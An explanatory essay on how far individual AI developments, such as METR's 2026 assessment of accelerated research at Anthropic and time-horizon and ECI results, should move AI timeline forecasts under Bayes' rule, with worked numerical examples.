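# How far a single AI development should move a timeline forecast

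## Timeline forecasts and what it means to update them

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing all the work of a software engineer or matching human experts in every field. A careful forecaster spreads probability over many dates and reserves some for the possibility that the milestone never arrives. This spread is the forecaster's arrival distribution. People usually summarise it with the median date, by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived, and the probability of arrival before a given year, such as 30% before 2030.

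The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, publishes its members' distributions. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the full automation of coding at a leading AI company, on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
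|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Halstead agree on the earliest date but differ by almost twenty years on the latest. Comparing only their medians, which are fourteen months apart, would miss this difference. All three distributions also stretch further to the late side than to the early side, because the earliest a milestone can arrive is now and it could take decades. The most likely year in such a distribution usually falls before the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the scenario in *AI 2027* around 2027 because they considered it the most likely year, and later added a note explaining that their medians were somewhat later.

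Updating a forecast means changing the arrival distribution in response to something learned. A forecast can move without any news about AI. If a forecaster gave 10% to arrival during 2026 and the year ends without it, the remaining 90% has to scale up to 100%, and the median moves to the date by which the original forecast gave a 55% chance of arrival. Forecasts also change when forecasters improve their methods. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines in late 2025 more because of improvements to its model than because of new evidence.

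### The choice of milestone

Two forecasts are comparable only if they concern the same milestone, and its wording can matter a great deal. A 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every task, and a median of 2116 for the full automation of every human occupation. The dates are 69 years apart, although one would expect them to be close, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* points out that the researchers also gave very different forecasts depending on whether they were asked to name a probability for a set year or a year for a set probability.

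The AI Futures Project defines its main milestones by a choice a company would make. Automated Coder (AC) is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. No company is likely to test either choice, so deciding whether AC or SAR has arrived will take some judgement. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is a broader milestone, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

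Evidence about one of these milestones may not apply equally to the others. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and several forecasters then brought forward their dates for superintelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns only the automation of AI research. Getting from SAR to TED-AI may also require data from fields outside AI research, and the assessment provides no evidence about that. If Tadepalli is right, a forecaster could reasonably move the SAR date by years and the TED-AI date much less. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out this obstacle and treats TED-AI as a further product of AI research. "Timelines"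 can also refer to more than the time until a system has a given ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, also lists the time until AI has some effect in the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

Forecasting platforms turn milestones into questions with written rules for settling them. Forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with one probability, such as the chance that a milestone arrives before 2030. For a date question, they give a distribution over dates, so this format is the closest match to an arrival distribution. For a numeric question, they give a distribution over a quantity, such as the best score on a test at the end of the year. For a multiple-choice question, they divide 100% among several outcomes.

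### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory fixes how far a belief should move once the forecaster has judged how well each hypothesis predicts an observation. The rule is Bayes' rule, and its odds form is the easiest to use:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express the belief before the observation, and the posterior odds express the belief after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

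If a doctor thinks a patient with a sore throat has a 20% chance of a bacterial infection, the odds are 1 to 4. A quick test is positive for 80% of people with the infection and 10% of people without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, so the doctor should now put the probability of infection at 67%. If the doctor had started at 2%, the same result would have raised the probability only to 14%.

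How dramatic a symptom looks does not affect this calculation. If the patient is in great pain, but other causes of a sore throat produce great pain just as often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the doctor should not change the estimate at all. But several undramatic signs can together be strong evidence. Five signs that each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 have a combined ratio of 7.6, nearly as high as the test's, if they are independent given the patient's true condition.

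The same procedure works on a whole arrival distribution, with each possible year as a hypothesis. The forecaster multiplies the probability of each year by the probability of seeing the new observation if that year were the true one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to judge how probable a new AI model's abilities would have been if the milestone were three years away, and how probable if it were thirty years away.

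### The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's time horizon measures an AI system's ability in human working time. METR assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has skilled people attempt them. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts, or an estimate if nobody succeeded. METR then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of task length rises. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It does not include how long the AI itself works on a task. In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, meaning it succeeded around half the time at tasks that would take a human software engineer about five hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

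A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures reported in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on the forum LessWrong. Anyone comparing two horizons has to check that both use the same rate.

Forecasters care about the time horizon mainly for its growth. From 2019 through 2025, its doubling time was slightly over six months. That rate is more trustworthy than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The newest models' horizons are the hardest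 to estimate because METR has few very long tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the central estimate was about 12 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, METR staff were reporting this difficulty in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

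Equal multiples on this scale are not equal amounts of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Kokotajlo notes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that, because of the way METR fits its curve, a model can in some cases get a shorter horizon after becoming strictly better at one group of tasks.

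The second measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. It combines many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, into a single scale. The method resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch assigns each model a number for ability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, choosing the numbers that together best reproduce all the known scores. A model tested on only some of the benchmarks still gets a place on the scale. A newer version uses a Bayesian statistical model. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* explains that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

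Raw percentages can understate progress at low scores, a problem that an index of this kind avoids. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to having been slow to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. But the ECI's units have no everyday meaning, and a single number hides differences between skills. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found the order reversed on a version of the index restricted to software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. A forecaster whose milestone is AC has reason to care more about the software version. A new overall score can still be compared with the existing trend. Claude Fable 5.2 reached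 a record 174 in November, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that this was above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

### Forecasting platforms and markets

Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, enter probabilities, revise them whenever they like, and earn points for accuracy once the question has an answer. The site combines their forecasts into a community prediction, giving recent ones more weight. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts instead. A contract might pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 30%. A trader who thinks the probability is 50% expects to gain 20 cents per contract, before fees, and buying contracts pushes the price up. Manifold works similarly, with play money.

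The two designs can respond to news at different speeds. A pooled forecast shifts as individual users come back and revise, while one confident trader with enough money can move a market price within minutes. Small errors in market prices for distant dates may persist, because a contract on 2035 ties up money for years and gives traders little reason to correct them. Prices also don't always reflect the available information well. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a startup founder's claim that his AI system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is one founder's account, but a profit that large would be very hard to make if the prices had been right.

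### Overreaction and underreaction

A forecaster overreacts by changing a belief more than Bayes' rule warrants given the evidence, and underreacts by changing it less. Forecasters can easily overreact to a striking result, because everyone discusses it at once and they may forget to ask how probable it already was. They can also underreact to a steady trend, in which each new model is a little better than the last. No single model seems to call for a revision, so an old estimate can stay in place while the evidence against it accumulates.

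Todd gives an example of slow updating from his own record. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been unsure whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, and often placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was defensible given the real uncertainty. It would have become underreaction if he had kept doing it while results continued to follow the faster trend, but he says he corrected the mistake by the end of 2025.

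A single forecast that turns out too slow is weak evidence of underreaction. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. But even a well-calibrated forecaster will see outcomes above such an upper bound one time in five, so only a run of misses in the same direction would show a bias.

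At the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for SAR was 2031. By 10 November 2026, he and all his co-authors on the update by Lifland and colleagues thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They named METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest single source of the change. Tadepalli thinks that people updated on it too quickly. Mowshowitz thinks that some people go too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected course of events, while many others are making revisions that they should have made months earlier. A forecaster who ignores a trend for a year and then overreacts to one report can arrive at a sensible date despite getting the size of both updates wrong.

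## Likelihood ratios for AI developments

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving before 2030, 40% in the 2030s, and 30% later or never. An AI company then reports a new result. The forecaster judges that this result had a 50% chance of appearing by now if the milestone will arrive before 2030, 30% if it will arrive in the 2030s, and 20% otherwise.

| Arrival | Prior | Probability of the result | Product | Posterior |
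|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 45% |
| 2030–2039 | 40% | 0.3 | 0.12 | 36% |
| Later or never | 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 18% |

The products add up to 0.33, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. If the forecaster spreads the middle portion of the probability evenly over the decade, the median before the result fell at the start of 2035, because reaching 50% took 20 of the decade's 40 percentage points on top of the 30 before 2030. After the result, reaching 50% takes only about 4.5 of the decade's 36.4 points, so the median moves to early 2031.

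The median is now almost four years earlier, although the result was only 2.5 times as probable in the fastest case as in the slowest. The forecaster still thinks the milestone will probably not arrive before 2030. The probability of arrival in any one year near the old median was only four percentage points, so each point that shifted to before the old median made the median about three months earlier. The flatter the distribution around the median, the further the same evidence would move it.

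Only the ratios between the three likelihoods matter. If they had been 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the result would have been unlikely under all three hypotheses, but the posterior would have been the same. If the likelihoods are instead 0.32, 0.30 and 0.29, the posterior is 31.7%, 39.6% and 28.7%, and the median moves from the start of 2035 to August 2034, which would barely affect a forecast rounded to the nearest year.

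### What shrinks a likelihood ratio

Noisy measurement pushes a likelihood ratio towards 1. Suppose AI is already speeding up AI research in 80% of the cases where the milestone is near and 20% of the cases where it is far away. Observing the speed-up directly would give a ratio of 4. But a survey that finds a speed-up 80% of the time when there is one, and 30% of the time when there isn't, would find one in 70% of the near cases and 40% of the far ones, which lowers the ratio to 1.75.

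Staff surveys at AI companies can be weak evidence about timelines. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report as evidence that its models were far from automating research. METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the response options were coarse, and such questions are hard to answer with calibration. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative. The same caution applies to survey results that point towards short timelines. In a thread that wunan quoted on LessWrong in November 2025, Hjalmar Wijk discussed Anthropic power users who reported a median uplift of 2 times from AI and a mean above 3. At face value, these numbers would mean that even the most aggressive scenarios had underestimated progress, but Wijk suspected that the numbers were inflated.

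A precise measurement can still be weak evidence if both hypotheses predict it. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, describes a slow and a fast scenario for AI progress and looks for observations that would distinguish them. Reasoning models' benchmark scores keep improving in both, but in the slow scenario the gains are limited to tidy problems with clear right answers. A new record on a mathematics test therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, while agents that people trust with messy work lasting many hours would favour the fast scenario. According to the essay, the most important question is probably how AI affects the speed of AI research, but people outside the leading companies probably won't be able to observe this.

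Companies also choose what to announce. Suppose a company runs ten ambitious projects, and each has a 10% chance of a striking success if timelines are long and a 30% chance if they are short. A success in a project picked at random would have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of short timelines. If the company announces any success and stays quiet about failures, the public has a 65% chance of hearing about at least one success if timelines are long and a 97% chance if they are short, so the announcement has a ratio of only 1.5. Silence would be much stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 12 in favour of long timelines. That holds only if the company would have announced a success, and companies sometimes have good reasons to keep one secret.

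### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is a rare case in which outsiders examined AI's effect on research inside a leading company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that, on well-specified tasks, the pace of improvement was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

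The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The slope rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment. Other reasonable analysis choices, such as different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark questions, gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later slope, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

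METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This share matters for a timeline forecast because a speed-up that comes from AI can grow as AI improves, while one that comes from a single new training method may fade. METR thought that other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Progress had changed pace before without AI doing the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four capability measures and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models. Faster progress alone is therefore weak evidence of automated research, although reasoning models can't fully explain METR's result, since the first ones appeared in 2024 and METR's baseline period already includes them.

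Readers have to take much of the case for the 80% on trust. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the company's reason was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Even for those who saw it, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't compute the likelihood ratio of the hidden data, but they can consider how probable it is that METR would reach this conclusion if it were true, and how probable if it were false.

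Several facts about METR bear on that question. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it lives on donations and takes no pay for such work, although AI companies do give it access and free use of their models. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR itself pointed out that criticising redactions could cost it access to companies in future. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes its conclusion somewhat stronger evidence than the same conclusion from people who had predicted it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

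Anthropic's disclosures earlier in the year made the acceleration look smaller than its private data suggested. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

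A company's choice of which models to release can also hide a trend. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump, at the model called Mythos. Adding the internal models makes that reading untenable and raises the estimate of the overall pace from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 1.9. So a forecaster can't simply discount everything an AI company discloses. Companies tend to publicise good results, but they may also withhold them out of secrecy or caution, and the size of the correction depends on which motive was stronger in each case.

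### How the AI Futures Project filtered its model

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model simulates many possible histories of AI progress, each with different values for uncertain quantities. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. They had added a new way of predicting when coding would be fully automated. It starts from the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, estimates how long the amount above 1 takes to double, and extrapolates until the factor reaches what an Automated Coder would provide.

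Less than three months later, METR published a report that was unexpected under this model. Lifland and colleagues first estimated how much of the doubled pace was due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the AI-driven speed-up is 1.8 when calculated additively (1 + 0.8) and 1.74 when calculated multiplicatively (2^0.8). Their own estimate was 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of their model-based ones, had given less than a 4% probability to an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026.

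Then, without changing the model's structure or parameter distributions, they kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and recorded when each one reached SAR. The median was February 2027. This is a crude use of Bayes' rule that assigns a likelihood of 1 to every history that matches and 0 to the rest.

February 2027 is only three months after the observation. A simpler extrapolation, which assumes the recent pace continues without speeding up further, gave July or September 2027, depending on whether it allowed for parameter uncertainty. Lifland and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The filtered model counts the additional speed-up from further automation. In its surviving histories, AI systems also usually had considerable research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments are worth running, by September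 2026. In the median history, they matched a median human researcher.

Requiring each history to also show an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the SAR date later, even though going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast. Under the model, 1.7 was very unlikely by November, so most of the histories that reached it climbed even more steeply, from a lower level in May. Such histories keep climbing and reach SAR within months. The May condition removes many of them and leaves histories with more gradual growth. A second data point constrains the slope as well as the current level, so the slope no longer comes from the model alone.

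The February 2027 result is based on the single value 1.7 and does not account for METR's range. If AI's share is 80% throughout, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace corresponds to an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.4. The low end matches the value the project used for May. It also falls within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz. At the low end, METR's finding would hardly have been surprising.

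A filter that accounted for this uncertainty would keep all the histories and weight each one by how probable METR's findings would be if that history were true. The model's prior would then matter. It gives a speed-up of at least 1.7 a probability of 4%, or odds of 1 to 24, so METR's findings would have to be 24 times as probable given a speed-up that large as given a smaller one to make the two equally likely. METR would not be surprised by a true pace of 1.3, so its measurement is unlikely to be that decisive by itself. Weighting would therefore leave a good deal of probability on smaller speed-ups, and the SAR median would probably fall later than February 2027. How much later depends on how far one trusts the model's 4%.

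### Updating inside a model and doubting it

Filtering changes which of a model's histories a forecaster believes, but it assumes that one of them is right. A result that had less than a 4% chance under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster had 80% confidence in the model and 20% in another account of AI progress that gave the same speed-up a 20% chance. If the speed-up is real, the likelihood ratio is about 5 to 1 against the model, and confidence in it falls from 80% to about 44%. The filtered date should then get less than half the weight in the forecaster's conclusion.

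The other account could give an earlier or a later date. Histories in the filtered model can reach 1.7 only through the model's own mechanisms, and in most of them automation keeps compounding. If part of the acceleration came from something outside the model, such as a one-time improvement in training, the filtered forecast would be too early. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in both their model's parameter values and its structure, but they described this analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

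They also didn't adopt the filtered median as their forecast. They compared it with several simpler methods:

| Method | What it extrapolates | SAR date |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | Simulated histories with a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each ECI point on the speed of software research | July or December 2027 |
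| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

All but one of these methods give dates in 2027, but their data overlap and most rely on information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The final judgement, that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, is more cautious than a median of February and depends less on the model being right.

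### How large the update should be

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, considers it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Since growth in compute had not sped up, algorithms had to improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. Finding such improvements takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must rise by the square of the desired acceleration, which is 4 to 9 times. Improvements also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so sustaining the new pace requires still more labour.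 Cotra estimates a labour uplift of about 10 times, with wide uncertainty.

If that is right, the observation distinguishes well between the two scenarios in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. In the slow scenario, AI makes human researchers only about twice as fast. Cotra notes that her figure also fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own uplift at around 12. Those reports add little, since they are the kind of evidence METR found uninformative in the spring. The calculation also depends on most of the acceleration coming from AI, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that.

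Mowshowitz made only a minor update because he already expected something like METR's result. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and people inside the AI companies had been warning loudly that timelines were short. A forecaster who had taken these signals into account would have given METR's finding a high probability in advance, and so would have learned little from it. Mowshowitz also infers that anyone who needed a major update must have made a mistake earlier. That seems too strong as a general rule, because events that careful forecasters give a 4% probability do sometimes happen. The inference is more persuasive in this case because much of the evidence was public before November.

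In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, updates strongly towards AI soon fully automating AI research, and moderately towards progress then continuing to accelerate until it produces superintelligence (an intelligence explosion). People often draw these two conclusions together. Shorter timelines follow fairly directly if one takes METR's report at face value, because AI is already speeding up research more than Davidson expected and is also improving faster.

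An intelligence explosion requires a feedback loop that gains strength even if computing power stays fixed. In this loop, better AI provides more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better AI. Davidson finds the link from better AI to more labour much stronger than he had thought, since about two years of progress on the index had produced a surprisingly large amount of extra labour. He makes only a small update about the link from labour to total effort. The pace of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra compute. The doubling doesn't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that limited compute would cap the acceleration at several times today's pace. He also updates a little about the link from effort to better AI, because some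 of the acceleration seems to have come from progress getting easier.

A reader who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should make a smaller update about AI's labour and a larger one about how easily effort turns into progress, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster. Davidson is less confident in an intelligence explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be, and says it could still go either way.

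Davidson also revised his reading of the evidence within a week. On 12 November he wrote that the doubling ruled out the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. Six days later he wrote only that it counted against the most extreme one. He had first relied on METR seeing no foreseeable bottlenecks, but in the second version he added that METR was not confident about this and that Anthropic had redacted its analysis of several bottlenecks. The later wording implies a smaller likelihood ratio for the same report and fits the published evidence better.

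Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, questions whether benchmark results predict much about real work. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their AI systems perform on tasks inside the companies, he compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time with the length predicted by converting ECI scores into METR time horizons. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. For the best models on 1 September, he calculates a predicted horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI of about 12 minutes. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a computer can score, while real work is messier. He credits METR with understanding this gap and trying to close it, including in the update by Kinniment and colleagues.

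A constant gap would delay the arrival dates without changing the trend. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the delay would be two and a half years if the horizon doubles every six months. A widening gap, which Naam claims, would be stronger evidence against short timelines. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations had predicted. But four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, and the 80% threshold makes the measure fragile, because no AI can reach it if more than a fifth of a company's tasks are impossible as posed.

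Naam addresses that objection in his replies to critics, along with the suggestions that the ECI may not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. The last suggestion is the most relevant to METR's estimate, because Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic. METR's result and his could both be correct. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks and, according to Bot Mutiny, considers the connection to broader real-world ability uncertain.

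Cotra's tenfold labour uplift makes the two harder to reconcile. If AI can reliably complete only tasks of about 12 minutes, researchers must spend much of their day specifying, checking and joining up its work, and it is hard to see how they could get ten times as much done. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible and wants the company to publish task data like OpenAI's. Those data would have a large likelihood ratio whatever the result. A horizon of a few minutes at Anthropic would be strong evidence against a tenfold uplift, and a horizon of many hours would suggest that the figures from OpenAI and Google are a poor guide to the company that METR studied.

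## Releases that match the existing trend

Results as unexpected as METR's assessment of Anthropic are rare. Many new models are on-trend releases, with a measured capability close to what the existing trend line predicted for their date. Most forecasters give some probability to a slowdown and some to an acceleration, and an on-trend release can count against both. Such a release should change nothing for a forecaster who was already certain the trend would continue.

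Suppose an on-trend release has a probability of 0.2 if progress is slowing down, 0.7 if it is steady and 0.3 if it is accelerating. A forecaster starts with 30% on a slowdown, 50% on steady progress and 20% on acceleration. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the release in that case gives 0.06, 0.35 and 0.06. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become about 13%, 74% and 13%, so the release makes steady progress more likely and both a slowdown and acceleration less likely.

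The effect on dates depends on when each path leads to the milestone. Assume the chance of arrival by 2030 is 10% with a slowdown, 20% with steady progress and 70% with acceleration, and the chances by 2040 are 30%, 80% and 90%. The table shows how the same release affects three forecasters' estimates. Each prior and posterior lists the percentages for slowdown, steady progress and acceleration, in that order.

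| Forecaster's main expectation | Prior | Posterior | Arrival by 2030 | Arrival by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 30 / 50 / 20 | 13 / 74 / 13 | 27% → 25% | 67% → 75% |
| Acceleration | 10 / 30 / 60 | 5 / 51 / 44 | 49% → 41% | 81% → 82% |
| Slowdown | 60 / 30 / 10 | 33 / 58 / 8 | 19% → 21% | 51% → 64% |

The forecaster who expected acceleration moves towards later dates, and the one who expected a slowdown moves towards earlier ones. The forecaster who expected steady progress becomes slightly less confident of arrival by 2030 and more confident of arrival by 2040, so calling this update simply "shorter" or "longer" timelines would be misleading.

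### Opposite updates from the same data

Forecasters had this argument about METR's original time horizon paper, published in March 2025. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, an essay on LessWrong, concluded that the paper had little to do with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, which the essay defines as AI that can replace most workers), except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. On METR's trend, AI systems would complete month-long software tasks in about five years, or perhaps two and a half if the recent faster pace continued. One reader disagreed with the essay, arguing that anyone who would have moved their forecast later if the trend had implied twenty years has to move it earlier on learning that it implies five. The reader added that someone who had expected an even faster trend could still reasonably move later.

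Another commenter, who had a timelines model, said the update should depend on the probability a forecaster already gave to AGI by 2027. Someone at 50%, as Kokotajlo had been, should go down a little, someone at 20–25% should stay about the same, and someone at 10% or less should probably go up.

Two forecasters who agree on the likelihood ratio for arrival by a given date must move in the same direction after a release. But they can agree on how likely the release is under each path of AI progress and still disagree on that ratio, because they give the paths different probabilities. In the example above, the forecaster who expected acceleration thinks arrival by 2030 would mostly come from acceleration, which makes an on-trend release fairly improbable, so the likelihood ratio for arrival by 2030 is 0.74. The forecaster who expected a slowdown thinks a later arrival would mostly come from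 a slowdown, which makes the release even less probable than acceleration does, so the ratio is 1.12.

The commenter's rule therefore depends on why a forecaster's probability is low. Someone might give a 10% probability because they are confident in a steady trend and think the milestone lies far along it. An on-trend release gives that person no reason to raise their estimate.

### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

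Ryan Greenblatt explained an update of this kind in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025 by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025. AI companies might greatly expand reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and get very large training runs to work well. This could have produced a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes.

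Progress had still been fast. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. That made 2025 around 50% faster than the historical rate, although a single jump at OpenAI's o3 model could explain the difference, with progress closer to the old rate since then. So a year on or somewhat above the trend made Greenblatt's timelines longer:

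| Full automation of AI research and development | Start of 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

The probability of arrival before 2029 fell by ten percentage points. Half of those points moved to 2029–2032, which raised the probability of arrival in that period by a fifth, while the probability of a later arrival rose by a tenth.

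Very short timelines became less likely because too many steps had to fit into the time left. Going from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes to one working month, or about 167 hours, takes between eight and nine doublings. At the 170 days per doubling that Greenblatt now expected, this would take four years. Getting there by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance. Even then, AI would have to get from month-long benchmark tasks to automating all research engineering, which Greenblatt thought would take around two years. Going from there to automating all AI research might take another three months to a year and a half.

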